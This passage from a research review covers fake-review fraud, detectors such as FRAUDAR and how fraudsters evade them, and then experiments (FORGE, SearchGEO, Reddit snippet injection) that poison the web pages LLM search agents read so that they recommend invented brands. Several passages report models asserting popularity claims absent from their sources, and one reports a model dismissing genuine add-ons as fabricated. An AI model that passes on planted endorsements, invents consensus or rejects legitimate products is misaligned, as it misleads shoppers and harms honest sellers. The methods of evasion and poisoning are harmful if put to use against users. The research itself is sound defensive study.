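The harm also depends on which sellers fake the most. Mayzlin and colleagues describe two models from 2006 that reach opposite conclusions. In Mayzlin's model, producers of worse products spend more on fake praise, which leads shoppers to make worse choices. Dellarocas showed that producers of better products may spend more, in which case faking helps shoppers find them. Sherry He and colleagues explain that this can happen when each improvement in a rating attracts more additional customers than the last. They consider this plausible on shopping sites,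 where a higher rating also moves a product up in search results.

Their Amazon data fit Mayzlin's model better. After recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%. Much of that rise could have occurred because fake five-star reviews were no longer diluting the complaints. But average ratings also ended up lower than when recruiting began, which is harder to explain by dilution unless earlier campaigns had already inflated them. Products that had been on Amazon for less than 60 days did especially badly. Two months after recruiting stopped, more than 20% of their new ratings were one star. Most of these sellers were evidently not using fake reviews to help a good new product get noticed.

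The later complaints are better evidence that shoppers fail to discount praise than the increase in sales is. Shoppers who had discounted it correctly would have received roughly the quality they expected. The increase in sales does not prove that they failed to, because a seller who stops faking loses sales even in the model where shoppers discount praise perfectly.

Shoppers seem to discount praise to some extent. Mayzlin and colleagues cite an earlier study in which book buyers responded less to positive reviews than to negative ones. They warn against applying this finding to hotels, because a hotel gains from attacking its neighbour, while a book may sell better if another book on the same subject does well. They suggest that fraud detectors consider a hotel's ownership and neighbours, which are much harder for a business to change than the wording of its reviews. Because these facts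 show only a motive to cheat, such a detector would also cast suspicion on honest independent hotels.

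## Tests of how fraudsters adapt to detectors

Most tests of detectors use reviews posted before the detector existed. Once a site starts using a detector, fraudsters have a reason to change whatever it looks for, and some changes are much easier to make than others. Researchers study this mainly by generating fake reviews or simulating fake accounts themselves, then measuring how well detectors detect them. These experiments show what fraudsters could do, but not how many do it.

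### Reviews written by machines

Yao, Viswanath and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Crowdturfing Attacks and Defenses in Online Review Systems*, trained a neural network on 617,000 five-star restaurant reviews from Yelp. The network wrote new reviews one character at a time, predicting each character from the ones before it. The researchers then tested a classifier trained on 77 features of wording in Yelp's filtered and unfiltered reviews. It caught 58% of the most convincing machine-written reviews, but only 18% of the reviews it flagged were machine-written. Flagging reviews at random would have achieved about 12%, the share of machine-written reviews in the dataset. These figures imply that the classifier also flagged about 35% of the genuine reviews.

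A plagiarism checker set to flag 5% of genuine reviews flagged only 4% of the machine-written ones, so the network was not simply copying. People also did poorly, catching only 16% of the most convincing fakes in 594 surveys that each showed 20 reviews of one restaurant. In a second round, readers who mistook a machine-written review for a real one rated its usefulness 3.15 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.28 for real reviews.

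Yao and colleagues also built a defence. They trained one network on machine-written reviews and another on real ones, then checked which of the two better predicted the characters of a new review. They measured the defence's F-score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The score was 0.98 after training on 120,000 reviews of each kind and 0.80 after 1,000 of each.

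A fraudster could weaken this defence by training a larger network. The largest one Yao and colleagues tested, twice the size of the next largest, lowered the detector's score by only 2.7% but increased the training time by 435%. They therefore expected the cost to stop all but the richest attackers. That argument is weaker now because technology companies have trained far larger models and let anyone use them for very little money, so a seller no longer has to train one.

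*Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* tested one of these models, ChatGPT o1. The researchers gave it 25 real Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had it write 25 more in a similar style. When 288 people in the UK judged whether each of the 50 reviews was real, they were right 50.8% of the time. They recognised 66% of the real reviews but only 36% of the generated ones, and the more confident people were no more accurate. They distrusted glowing praise, which made fake complaints especially likely to fool them.

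Seven language models, including the one that wrote the fakes, judged the same reviews. None was right more than half the time, and together they caught only 9% of the fakes. Most labelled nearly every review real, and the models missed longer fakes more often. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 61% of the real reviews as fake but only 31% of the generated ones. It may have detected a real difference but labelled the two kinds the wrong way round, although with 25 reviews of each kind the gap could be partly chance.

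The study's subtitle describes fake reviews as "indistinguishable to humans and machines", which is too broad because the study used one generator and chatbots from early 2025, and did not test any program trained to detect machine-written text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested such programs on 1,992 passages that included Amazon and restaurant reviews. An open-source detector wrongly flagged up to 78% of human writing, but Pangram, a commercial one, made almost no errors. On short texts, Pangram did worst on restaurant reviews written by Gemini 2.0 Flash, missing 2% of them, according to the news site The Decoder. Two other commercial detectors did well on long passages but performed poorly on very short ones. This matters because the Amazon reviews that the "Hidden Persuaders" researchers sampled averaged only 30 words.

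Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram was the only detector they tested that could keep false alarms to 0.5% of human texts without losing accuracy. If 5% of reviews were machine-written and a detector caught 98% of them at that false-alarm rate, 91% of the reviews it flagged would be machine-written. That precision is far better than that of the classifiers that look for signs of lying.

### Disguised text and honest users of AI

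Fraudsters can respond with "humanizers", tools that rewrite machine-written text to get it past detectors. In *DAMAGE* (2025), Masrour, Emi and Spero studied 19 humanizers and paraphrasing tools and found that many detectors failed on the rewritten text. They trained a detector on such text, then trained another model to evade it, and report that the detector remained effective. All three work for Pangram Labs, which sells detection software. Pangram says that some of its internal models catch humanized text almost perfectly, but that it does not release them because they flag more human writing as machine-written.

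Some kinds of rewriting disguise AI-generated text better than others. In *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025), paraphrasing by a small language model lowered the scores of three detectors by only 0.3 to 5.2 points out of 100. But *DetectRL-X* (2026) compared four kinds of paraphrase, and in one set of tests the same classifier scored 99 on one kind and 33 on another, so a detector's score on one disguise is a poor guide to its score on the next. Detectors have also made some progress on newer models. The detector in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) beat its rivals on text from OLMo 3.1, a recent open model, even at false-alarm rates close to 1%, though sellers can rent much stronger models.

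Even a perfect detector of machine writing would miss fake reviews that sellers pay people to write, and it might flag honest reviews that guests asked a chatbot to tidy up. Ziv, Unger and Geva (2026), in *The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems*, found that AI-generated hotel reviews differ systematically from human ones. They also cite earlier work in which AI paraphrases of hotel reviews resembled one another more than they resembled the human originals. A batch of generated reviews may therefore be easier to spot than a single one, although honest guests who use the same chatbot will also start to sound alike.

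### Accounts with a past

To get past a filter that checks behaviour, a fraudster needs accounts that look ordinary. On Dianping, reviews from reputable accounts were the most likely to survive the filter, so fraudsters needed accounts that looked reputable. Li and colleagues, who studied posting times on the site, describe three ways to get them: breaking into other people's accounts, paying the owners, or "raising" new accounts. The first two provide a real person's history but are expensive, so fraudsters turned to raising accounts.

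Building up an account's history of innocent reviews probably takes less work now than it did at the time of that study, whose data end in 2014, because a language model can write the reviews. The fraudster still has to post them over months, but can do this with hundreds of accounts at the same time.

Software also makes it easier to avoid suspicious timing. Yao and colleagues point out that a program can post at any pace, whereas hired reviewers tend to post soon after they receive a job. However, a seller whose sales are falling may not want to spread 50 reviews over a year.

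### Camouflage and FRAUDAR

Fraudsters can camouflage their accounts against network detectors by also reviewing honest products. Hijacked accounts are already camouflaged, because their owners have reviewed products they really bought. Camouflage can mislead a graph neural network, which classifies an account partly by its neighbours. *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters* (2020) warns that such detectors perform badly if they ignore camouflage.

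Hooi, Song and colleagues (2016), in *FRAUDAR*, proposed a way to make camouflage useless. Their program, also called FRAUDAR, gives each group of accounts and products a score:

score = (sum of the weights of all reviews within the group) / (number of accounts + number of products).

Each review of a product with d reviews has a weight of 1/ln(d + 5), so reviews of popular products count for less. Without this adjustment, the many honest people who review the same bestsellers would look like a conspiracy. Hooi and colleagues explain in a longer version of the paper that a product with 100 reviews, all from one group of accounts, is also more suspicious than a product with 1,000 reviews of which 100 come from that group. Each review has a weight of 0.21 for the first product and 0.14 for the second.

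The groups below are invented. In the first three, every account has reviewed all 20 products.

| Group | Reviews within the group | Total reviews per product | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 paid accounts, 20 clients' products | 1,000 | 100 | 3.07 |
| The same group, after each account also reviews 20 unrelated products | 1,000 | 100 | 3.07 |
| 50 honest accounts, 20 bestsellers | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1.55 |
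| 50 paid accounts, one client's product | 50 | 100 | 0.21 |

Camouflage leaves the score at 3.07 because it only adds reviews outside the group. The weights inside the group stay the same, since they depend on how many reviews the clients' products have, not on how many each account has written. If FRAUDAR gave less weight to reviews from busy accounts, fraudsters could lower their score by posting more.

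To find the highest-scoring group, FRAUDAR starts with every account and product, removes the one that contributes least, and repeats this until nothing is left. It then returns the best group it passed through. Hooi and colleagues prove that this group has at least half the highest possible score. From this they derive a ceiling on how many reviews m fake accounts can post on n products without detection:

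2(m + n) × g × ln(m/λ + 5),

where g is the score of the group that FRAUDAR returns and λ is the smallest share of fakes among any of those products' reviews. With TripAdvisor data and λ set at one half, 50 fake accounts working for 100 to 1,000 hotels would have to post less than one review per hotel on average. The ceiling was higher for Amazon, where the densest honest groups leave fakes more room to hide.

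This guarantee limits how much a group can do across many products, but hardly limits the damage to any one product. The 50 accounts that praise a single product score only 0.21. An obscure product and its only reviewer together score 0.28, even when the review is honest, so almost any real site contains groups that FRAUDAR scores as more suspicious than those 50 accounts.

In simulated attacks on a sample of Amazon data, Hooi and colleagues added 200 fake accounts that reviewed 200 products. FRAUDAR's F-score was above 0.95 with or without camouflage, as long as each account reviewed at least eight of the products on average. A competing program reached 0.9 only when there was no camouflage and the accounts reviewed more than 12 products each. Fraudsters could respond by having their accounts review fewer products in common, and *Catching Loosely Synchronized Behavior in Face of Camouflage*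 (2018) reports that FRAUDAR is vulnerable to this.

### Training a detector against an opponent

Instead of waiting for fraudsters to respond, researchers can build the response into the training. Dou, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Spammer Detection by Nash Reinforcement Learning*, set up a game between a simulated spammer, who can mix five tactics, and a defender, who can mix five existing detectors, including SpEagle and FRAUDAR. In each of 50 rounds, the spammer adds fake reviews to Yelp data and the defender removes the 1% of reviews that look most suspicious. The program, Nash-Detect, then estimates how much the surviving fakes would raise the businesses' revenue. The spammer shifts towards the tactics that earned the most, and the defender gives more weight to the detectors that are best at catching the most damaging fakes. The defender is looking for

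min over q of [max over p of H(p, q)],

where p is the mix of tactics, q is the mix of detectors, and H is the revenue gained. In other words, it wants the mix that does best against the spammer's best reply.

Measuring revenue as well as recall showed that four of the five detectors could catch up to 80% of the fakes while barely reducing the spammer's gain, because they caught many reviews from new accounts but missed a few from established ones. On the Chicago data, the new-account tactic had an effect of 0.5 to 0.6 on the study's scale, regardless of the detector. The other four tactics had an effect of about 4.9 against almost every detector. FRAUDAR cut the effect of one of them to 1.4 but hardly reduced that of two others.

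Part of this gap comes from the revenue formula, which gives extra weight to "elite" accounts, defined here as accounts with more than ten reviews. The formula is based on research about Yelp, where customers can see an account's status. Fake reviews from new accounts would probably have more influence on readers who cannot tell new accounts from established ones.

Dou and colleagues then tested the trained mix on new sets of fake accounts. It allowed less harm than any single detector on two of the three Yelp datasets. On the third, FRAUDAR by itself did better, because the fake accounts had longer histories and formed denser groups. Nash-Detect can train the mix only against tactics that its designers include, and the simulated spammer never used camouflage or changed the wording or pace of its reviews.

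Newer detectors are designed to catch accounts that imitate both the text and the links of genuine users. *CAMERA* (2026) found that methods designed to ignore camouflage links worked well on Reddit data but poorly on Instagram data. Its program learns from each dataset which kinds of evidence to trust, and it beat the alternatives on most tests, which included Amazon and Yelp data. These datasets already existed, so the results cannot show how fraudsters would respond to CAMERA.

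### What a signal costs to imitate

A signal stays useful after fraudsters learn about it if faking it costs much more than producing it honestly. A review's wording no longer meets this condition. In 2017, Yao and colleagues found fake Yelp reviews offered for an average of about $20 on one forum. A language model can now write the text for almost nothing, so a fraudster pays mainly for the account that posts it.

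Requiring a purchase works better, because an honest reviewer has already bought the air fryer to cook with, while a seller who wants a fake review has to give one away. "Hidden Persuaders" concludes that review sites need trustworthy checks on purchases, since neither people nor chatbots could tell fake reviews from real ones by their text. But a seller can still get past this protection by covering the cost of the purchase, which was about $19 for the $25 product in the earlier example, and will do so if the review brings in enough customers.

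The more often a fraudster can reuse an account with a believable history, the less each fake review costs. Suppose such an account costs $40 to raise (an invented figure). Fifty accounts that each review the same 20 products can post 1,000 reviews for $2,000, or $2 per review, but they form the kind of group that FRAUDAR finds most easily. Using a separate account for every review avoids this overlap but raises the cost to $40,000. Network detection is therefore most effective on sites where accounts are expensive, because it forces fraudsters to keep replacing them. On a forum where opening an account takes only an email address, a fraudster can use each account once, leaving little overlap to detect.

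## Experiments that plant a false recommendation in a few pages

An assistant may read only ten pages before it recommends an air fryer, so one dishonest post among them could matter much more than it would in an average of a thousand reviews. To measure this effect, researchers alter copies of web pages, give them to a model and count how often it recommends the planted product. Because they know which text is fake, they avoid the doubtful labels that weaken most studies of fake reviews. But they also choose what the fake text looks like, and often whether the model sees it, and the results depend heavily on these choices.

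### From hidden instructions to ordinary praise

Aggarwal and colleagues coined the term "generative engine optimization" and studied it in 2023 and 2024 as a form of honest editing. They showed that quotations, statistics and an authoritative tone can make an assistant more likely to use a page. In 2024, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr studied dishonest uses and got commercial assistants to promote invented products. Their planted text gave the model direct instructions, such as to mention only one product. These instructions look out of place on a product page, so a filter can look for them.

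More recent experiments use text that could pass for a customer's opinion, which seems to work at least as well as instructions. Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026), in *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, tried both on two Claude models and found that plain claims usually worked better.

### Invented brands in real search results

Luo and Chen built a test called FORGE that covers 225 kinds of product and service, from phones to restaurants in Shenzhen. For each one they wrote a question in Chinese, such as a request for the five screen protectors most worth buying, and saved ten pages that a search engine returned in April 2026. They then replaced the most prominent real brand on each of the top three pages with an invented one, the same on all three. They left the web addresses, the order of the pages and the surrounding praise unchanged. Twelve models read the ten pages and answered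 the question.

The fooled rate is the share of answers that contain the invented brand. It averaged 42.7% and ranged from 13.3% for Gemini 3 Flash to 73.8% for Ministral 3, a small model that anyone can download. An answer that warned against the brand would also count as fooled, but in 99% of the 1,154 cases the brand appeared in the model's list of recommendations. It came first in 57% of them. Rewording the prompt or the question changed the rates of two models by at most about 5 percentage points.

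Larger models were not reliably safer. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended the invented brand three times as often as Gemini 3 Flash, its smaller sibling.

Luo and Chen tried two other ways of altering the top three pages, using 75 of the products. In one, they inserted a short paragraph praising the invented brand and left the rest of each page unchanged. In the other, they replaced the whole text with a made-up review.

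| Model | Brand swapped (225 products) | Paragraph added (75) | Whole text replaced (75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 9% | 56% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 0% | 69% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 3% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 31% | 7% | 73% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37% | 11% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 68% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 46% | 13% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 61% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 7% | 24% |
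| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 23% | 85% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 73% | 44% | 100% |
| Ministral 3 | 74% | 51% | 99% |
| Average | 43% | 25% | 78% |

On the same 75 products, swapping the brand gave an average of 38%.

The added paragraph is closest to what a seller can do on someone else's page. GPT-5.4 never recommended the invented brand in that test, and three other models did so in at most 7% of cases. Luo and Chen suggest that the real brands still on the page lead the model back to products it knows. But the paragraph also mentioned the invented brand less often than the other alterations did, so they could not separate the two explanations. Their suggestion also doesn't fit Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, which recommended the invented brand more often with the added paragraph than with the swap.

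A brand swap makes an unusually strong case for the invented brand because it transfers praise that people wrote about real products to that brand on three pages at once. The original pages seldom agreed. In a typical set of ten, seven to nine different brands were the most prominent on at least one page, so a brand that led three pages appeared to have more support than most real ones. A careful person who knew nothing about the market might also have recommended it. The high rates therefore show mainly that the models' own knowledge often didn't stop them from recommending the invented brand once the pages had been corrupted.

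### How many pages it takes

Luo and Chen varied the number of altered pages for six open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. They tested only three categories, in which the models were relatively hard to fool: phones and computers, home appliances, and electronic accessories. On average, the six models were fooled 13% of the time with one altered page, 36% with three and 78% with all ten.

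With only the top page altered, GLM-4.6V-Flash and Ministral 3 recommended the invented brand in 27% of cases, while two of the Qwen models did so in 2%. With all ten pages altered, Qwen3.6-27B still left the invented brand out more than half the time. It had no unaltered page to draw on, so it must have relied largely on what it had learned in training.

A single altered page had much less effect below first place. The average fell from 13% in first place to between 1% and 4% in each of the other nine positions. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position, because each position held a different page. But many answers changed when Luo and Chen reordered the same pages as a defence, which suggests that position itself matters.

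### Why restaurants were easier to fake than phones

The models recommended an invented restaurant in 81.7% of cases but an invented brand of phone or computer equipment in only 22.8%. Rates were also high for personal services such as massage (60.6%), supplements (60.0%) and skincare (56.7%). The rate for hotels (31.7%) was closer to the rate for home appliances than to the rate for restaurants, perhaps because the models were trained on information about the large hotel chains.

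To test whether knowledge of brands explains the pattern, Luo and Chen asked the six open-weight models for recommendations without giving them any pages. They measured agreement between two models' lists by dividing the number of brands on both lists by the number on at least one. Two lists of five brands with three in common score 3/7, or 0.43. Categories with more agreement had lower fooled rates, with a correlation of −0.65 across the 15 categories. Agreement accounts for about 42% of the variation in fooled rates between categories (0.65² = 0.42).

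The web pages may explain some of the rest. Within four of the models, the fooled rate correlated more strongly on average with the number of different brands on a category's pages (0.69) than with how well the model's own suggestions matched those of other models (−0.57). Ten pages about restaurants had about nine different leading names, compared with about seven for phones and computers. Three pages that agree on a name stand out more when the other seven each favour a different one. An assistant may therefore be easiest to fool where honest opinion is most divided, even if it knows the market well.

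*The Popular Get More Popular* (Monaco, Lenti and Pierri, 2026) tested the effect of a familiar name more directly. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked five product pages, and only the brand and product names on one page were changed. Across 24 shopping questions from the Italian market, that page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real names and 3.65 under invented ones, a loss of 0.44 places. Rewriting the page to be more persuasive without changing any facts moved it by only about 0.02 places.

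A lesser-known real brand did about as well as a famous one in this experiment, so the result apparently depended on whether the model recognised the name at all. The penalty for an unknown name is too small to keep invented products out of the recommendations, but it also hurts honest new manufacturers.

Luo and Chen repeated their test in English with ten products in each of three categories. The categories ranked in the same order, with fooled rates of 43% for smartphones, 58% for skincare and 87% for restaurants in San Francisco. Individual models' results changed much more. Gemini 3 Flash was fooled by 7% of the invented brands in the Chinese questions about phones and computers but by 70% in the English questions about smartphones, so the most resistant model in one language can apparently be among the weakest in another.

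### Reasoning and invented popularity

In FORGE, writing out a chain of reasoning before answering seemed to make models worse at spotting a brand that appears nowhere else. Luo and Chen ran two open-weight models on all 225 products with reasoning switched on and off. Qwen3.5-9B was fooled on 56.9% of them with reasoning and 38.7% without it, and GLM-4.6V-Flash on 80.4% and 71.6%. Qwen3.5-9B was fooled on 53 products only when it reasoned, and on 12 only when it did not.

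The size of this effect is uncertain. In the main test, the same two models had rates of 45.8% and 73.3% on the same products, apparently also with reasoning on. Switching reasoning off lowered the rates by only 7 and 2 points compared with those figures.

When a model mentioned the invented brand but decided against it, its reasoning had a median length of about 8,000 characters, compared with about 1,400 when it recommended the brand. The longer reasoning may have helped the model catch the fake, or a model that already doubts a brand may write more about it.

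Models that recommended an invented brand often described it as popular. Claude Opus 4.7 described Langyu, an invented brand of screen protector, as frequently recommended by technical communities such as the Chinese forum V2EX. DeepSeek V4 Pro called it the king of value and reputation. The altered pages contained neither claim. Luo and Chen counted how often 14 phrases of this kind appeared, and found them 1.5 to 11 times as common in answers that recommended an invented brand as in answers that did not.

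The same DeepSeek answer also called a real brand, UGREEN, a favourite of user communities, so the model may use such phrases in any recommendation, not only for invented brands. Either way, they mislead shoppers, because the model can turn a single altered page into a claim about what many people think.

### One comment on a page that agents often read

FORGE assumes that the altered pages are already among the ten that the model reads. Zhang and colleagues also measured how often planted text reaches the model. They asked three open-source research agents (Co-STORM, STORM and OmniThink) 176 questions on 11 topics and noted which user-generated page came up most often for each topic. They then ran the questions again with a program that added about 13 words to that page's search snippet whenever the search engine returned it. The added words recommended an invented business or product.

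In one run, they added a sentence about Sol Azteca, a Mexican restaurant that does not exist, to the snippet of a Reddit thread about food in Austin. In its report, the agent described Sol Azteca as "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

For a report to name the invented business, the altered text must first reach the agent, which Zhang and colleagues call exposure, and the model must then use it. The overall rate is the product of the two:

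share of reports naming it = exposure × share naming it once exposed.

For Co-STORM, this is 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7%. The table gives the same calculation for all three agents, first with one altered snippet, then with three, and then with text added to three complete Reddit threads. (Some products differ slightly because of rounding.)

| Altered text | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
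| One snippet | 60.6% × 50.6% = 30.7% | 76.2% × 48.6% = 37.1% | 57.4% × 37.8% = 21.7% |
| Three snippets | 66.1% × 61.9% = 40.9% | 87.5% × 52.4% = 45.8% | 78.7% × 41.7% = 32.8% |
| Three full threads | 35.7% × 52.5% = 18.8% | 75.6% × 40.6% = 30.7% | 61.7% × 29.7% = 18.3% |

According to the study's abstract, 38% to 51% of reports cited the planted text. In the results, these figures are the share of reports that named the invented business, counting only reports where the altered snippet had reached the agent. Of all reports, 22% to 37% named it.

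Zhang and colleagues conclude that the limit on the attack is whether the search returns the altered page. This is true of citations in Co-STORM, which cited the page every time the search returned it. Recommendations also depend on whether the model includes the planted name. Out of 100 questions to Co-STORM, the attack failed about 39 times because the search did not return the page and about 30 times because the model left the name out.

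In the tests with full threads, the planted text was about 130 words at the end of a discussion of about 1,000 words, and it made up less than 4% of everything the agent retrieved. Zhang and colleagues compare these results with those for a single snippet, which makes the longer context seem to offer little protection. Three altered snippets are a fairer comparison, and the share of exposed reports that named the invented business was 9 to 12 percentage points lower with full threads than with those. The extra text therefore helped somewhat, even though the planted passage was ten times as long.

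### Differences between topics

The next table shows how often a report named the invented business or product once a single altered snippet had reached the agent.

| Topic | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunch in Detroit | 89% | 70% | 30% |
| Dating apps for divorced men over 50 | 73% | 82% | 40% |
| Alternatives to AAA roadside assistance | 67% | 100% | 45% |
| Mexican food near Austin | 63% | 27% | 50% |
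| Antivirus software | 50% | 60% | 20% |
| Cancelling Comcast Xfinity | 41% | 44% | 62% |
| Cancelling Amazon Prime | 29% | 40% | 50% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 30% | 0% | 22% |
| Roomba i3 or Dyson V15 | 14% | 18% | – |

Brunch places were easy to fake here, as restaurants were in FORGE. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models are less likely to accept claims about an unknown cryptocurrency than about an unknown roadside service. A third product probably had little chance in the vacuum cleaner comparison, because the user had already named the two products to compare.

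Many of these percentages are rough because they come from about ten runs. Co-STORM named the invented service for cancelling Comcast in 41% of exposed runs in the table but 72% in a separate test of different text lengths, although the planted text was about 13 words long both times.

Two further topics, supplements for building muscle and for losing weight, are missing from the table because the agents' searches almost never returned the chosen page. But moderators of a Reddit community about supplements then reported that people were already trying to influence AI answers through its threads. Zhang and colleagues therefore ran a larger test on Co-STORM with 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts about supplements. The planted text recommended an invented compound. It reached the agent in 99 runs and appeared as a suggestion in 46 reports:

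21.5% × 46.5% = 10.0%.

Once the agent had seen the text, it was almost as likely to pass it on as in the earlier tests. The overall rate was lower because the questions were more varied and the agent saw the text less often. It might see the text even less often with questions from the general public, since questions adapted from Reddit posts are more likely than most to bring up Reddit pages.

### From a simulated comment to a real one

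Zhang and colleagues posted nothing on Reddit, to avoid misleading real users, so their figures assume that a comment stays online, gets indexed by a search engine, and appears in the snippet. Reddit told 404 Media (*It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search*) that it has detected and removed manipulated content for 20 years and will ask suspicious automated accounts to prove that a human runs them. If moderators removed half of the planted comments in time, Co-STORM's exposure would fall from 60.6% to about 30%, and the overall rate from 30.7% to about 15%.

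The choice of pages may also have made the agents more likely to see the planted text. The researchers picked each page by looking at the agents' searches for the same questions, which an outside seller cannot see. But they always put the planted text at the end of the page, where an agent is most likely to cut it off.

Real sellers get their text into answers. *GEOHunter* (2026) found that one network of paid articles on Chinese platforms accounted for 4.5% to 20% of the retrievable pages that nine assistants cited, depending on how strictly the researchers attributed pages to the network.

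Planted text may not need to recommend or praise a product to get it into an assistant's answers. Kriplani and Wang (2026), in *Characterizing Adversarial GEO via Implicit Brand Injection*, added one neutral mention of an invented brand to an ordinary article. In the setting where this worked best, 62.7% of answers named the brand. But the system searched a fixed collection of 1,000 articles, where an altered page has far less competition than on the open web, and the models that wrote the answers were small or old.

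All three agents in the Reddit experiment used GPT-4o-mini, a small model that is now well out of date. The researchers could not test OpenAI's and Google's commercial research tools, because they could not change what those tools retrieve without publishing fake content on the live web. The results may not apply to OpenAI's tool in particular, which cited user-generated pages only three times across the 176 questions.

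### Newer models that search for themselves

In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6-sol, both newer than any in FORGE. They mixed 770 fake pages promoting invented brands into a collection of about 72,000 real ones. The models saw only titles, addresses and dates at first, then chose which pages to open and what to search for next. Half of the 120 questions asked for a recommendation or comparison, and half asked the model to check something.

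In the simplest version, the fake pages made direct claims with little supporting evidence. Among runs in which a model came across an invented brand, Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed it in 29.7% and GPT-5.6-sol in 33.3%. The ten models ranged from 26.6% to 59.7%. Because these percentages count only those runs, they are comparable to Co-STORM's 50.6%, not its overall rate of 30.7%. They appear to rest on only about 60 runs per model, so the gap between Claude and GPT is too small to show a real difference.

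The newer models are clearly not immune, but we can't tell from these results whether they resist better than the models in FORGE, which used different questions, different pages and a different definition of success. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released even newer models.

In this experiment, turning on reasoning lowered the share of endorsements across all three versions of the fake pages, from 47.8% to 38.1% for Kimi K3 and from 50.3% to 34.2% for Qwen3.8-27B. These models could run another search if they had doubts, whereas those in FORGE had to work with ten fixed pages, three of them corrupted. Bi and colleagues found that both models endorsed fewer invented brands when they could keep searching than when they had to answer from one set of results. Reasoning may therefore protect an assistant only if the assistant can look for evidence beyond the pages it started with, but the two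 experiments also used different models, which could explain the difference instead.

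## Experiments that plant agreement among several sources

A seller who wants an assistant to recommend an air fryer can publish a test report, a news item and a forum thread that all praise it. A model may mistake these for three independent opinions. In FORGE's main test, Luo and Chen altered three pages at once, but they used real pages and changed only the brand name. Other researchers have written the agreeing pages themselves, which lets them vary the apparent number of sources, how much the wording differs, and whether the sources cite one another.

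### Three sources that agree

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes SearchGEO, a test built from 44 English questions about health, finance, law and consumer software. Each question can be answered by naming a product or service, such as a password manager, and the planted pages promote an invented one. Thirteen models searched through a program that returned saved Google results, with planted pages in place of the first result or the first three. If a model searched again, closely related searches used the same saved results and could also return planted pages. Other searches went to the live web, which contained no planted pages.

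The researchers compared five kinds of manipulation:

- hidden text, which a model may read in a page's code but a visitor does not see
- a misleading snippet, which praises a product that the page itself never mentions
- forged authority, a single page that looks like the work of an institution
- separate agreement, in which three different kinds of source recommend the same product without citing one another
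- a citation chain, in which an authoritative-looking page makes a claim, a review cites that page, and a forum post cites both

GPT-5.4-mini, one of the 13 models, also judged whether each answer endorsed the invented product. A recommendation counted as an endorsement even if it came with advice to consult a professional. Without planted pages, no model endorsed an invented product in 572 runs. The table shows the attack success rate, which here means the share of answers that endorsed the product.

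| Model | Forged authority | Separate agreement | Citation chain | All conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0% | 2% | 2% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 7% | 9% | 23% | 6.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9% | 2% | 30% | 7.2% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7% | 9% | 30% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11% | 9% | 32% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 27% | 30% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 14% | 30% | 41% | 14.4% |
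| MiniMax M2.7 | 25% | 30% | 45% | 17.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23% | 34% | 61% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 52% | 50% | 21.2% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25% | 45% | 75% | 25.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 27% | 73% | 66% | 31.4% |
| Average | 14% | 25% | 37% | 13.4% |

The last column includes hidden text and misleading snippets, which on average worked in less than 3% of cases. The other columns are based on only 44 questions per model, so even a model that endorsed none of the 44 products could have a true endorsement rate of up to about 7%.

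The most resistant models seem to resist in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often pointed out that some results might be part of a coordinated campaign, then based its answer on the other results. GPT-5.4-mini usually searched only once, and Chen and colleagues think it relied mostly on information from its training. DeepSeek V4 Pro searched almost five times per question and still endorsed 9% of the products.

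The two lowest rates are less reassuring in light of a separate test, in which the researchers asked for add-ons to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and planted three agreeing sources that recommended an invented add-on. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, but it also gave no useful answer in ten runs without planted pages, and in eight of those it dismissed OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons as fabricated or unsafe. An assistant that dismisses genuine products in this way would be little help to an honest new company.

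### More sources, or the same source again

Chen and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash one, two or three of the different sources that agreed, and it endorsed the product in 39%, 55% and 77% of cases respectively. When they repeated one institutional-looking page up to three times, the rate stayed roughly the same. They conclude that extra pages persuade the model only if they come from different sources.

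The repeated page came from the forged-authority condition, and the experiment did not include a test with three copies of a page from the separately agreeing set, so part of the difference may come from the kind of page. The experiment also covered only one model.

A model can reasonably become more confident as sources accumulate, as long as it considers that they may share an origin. A shared origin is usually not visible in the text of separate reviews, but much of it is visible in a citation chain. A reader can see that the review and the forum post both depend on the first page, so the three should count for little more than one. Yet for eight of the ten models from companies other than Google, the chain worked better than separate agreement, and for the other two the rates were equal.

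Chen and colleagues suggest that most models endorse an unfamiliar product only when there is an authoritative source as well as agreement. They did not test a chain without the authoritative page, so the results cannot show how much the citations added.

### Answers that shift without an endorsement

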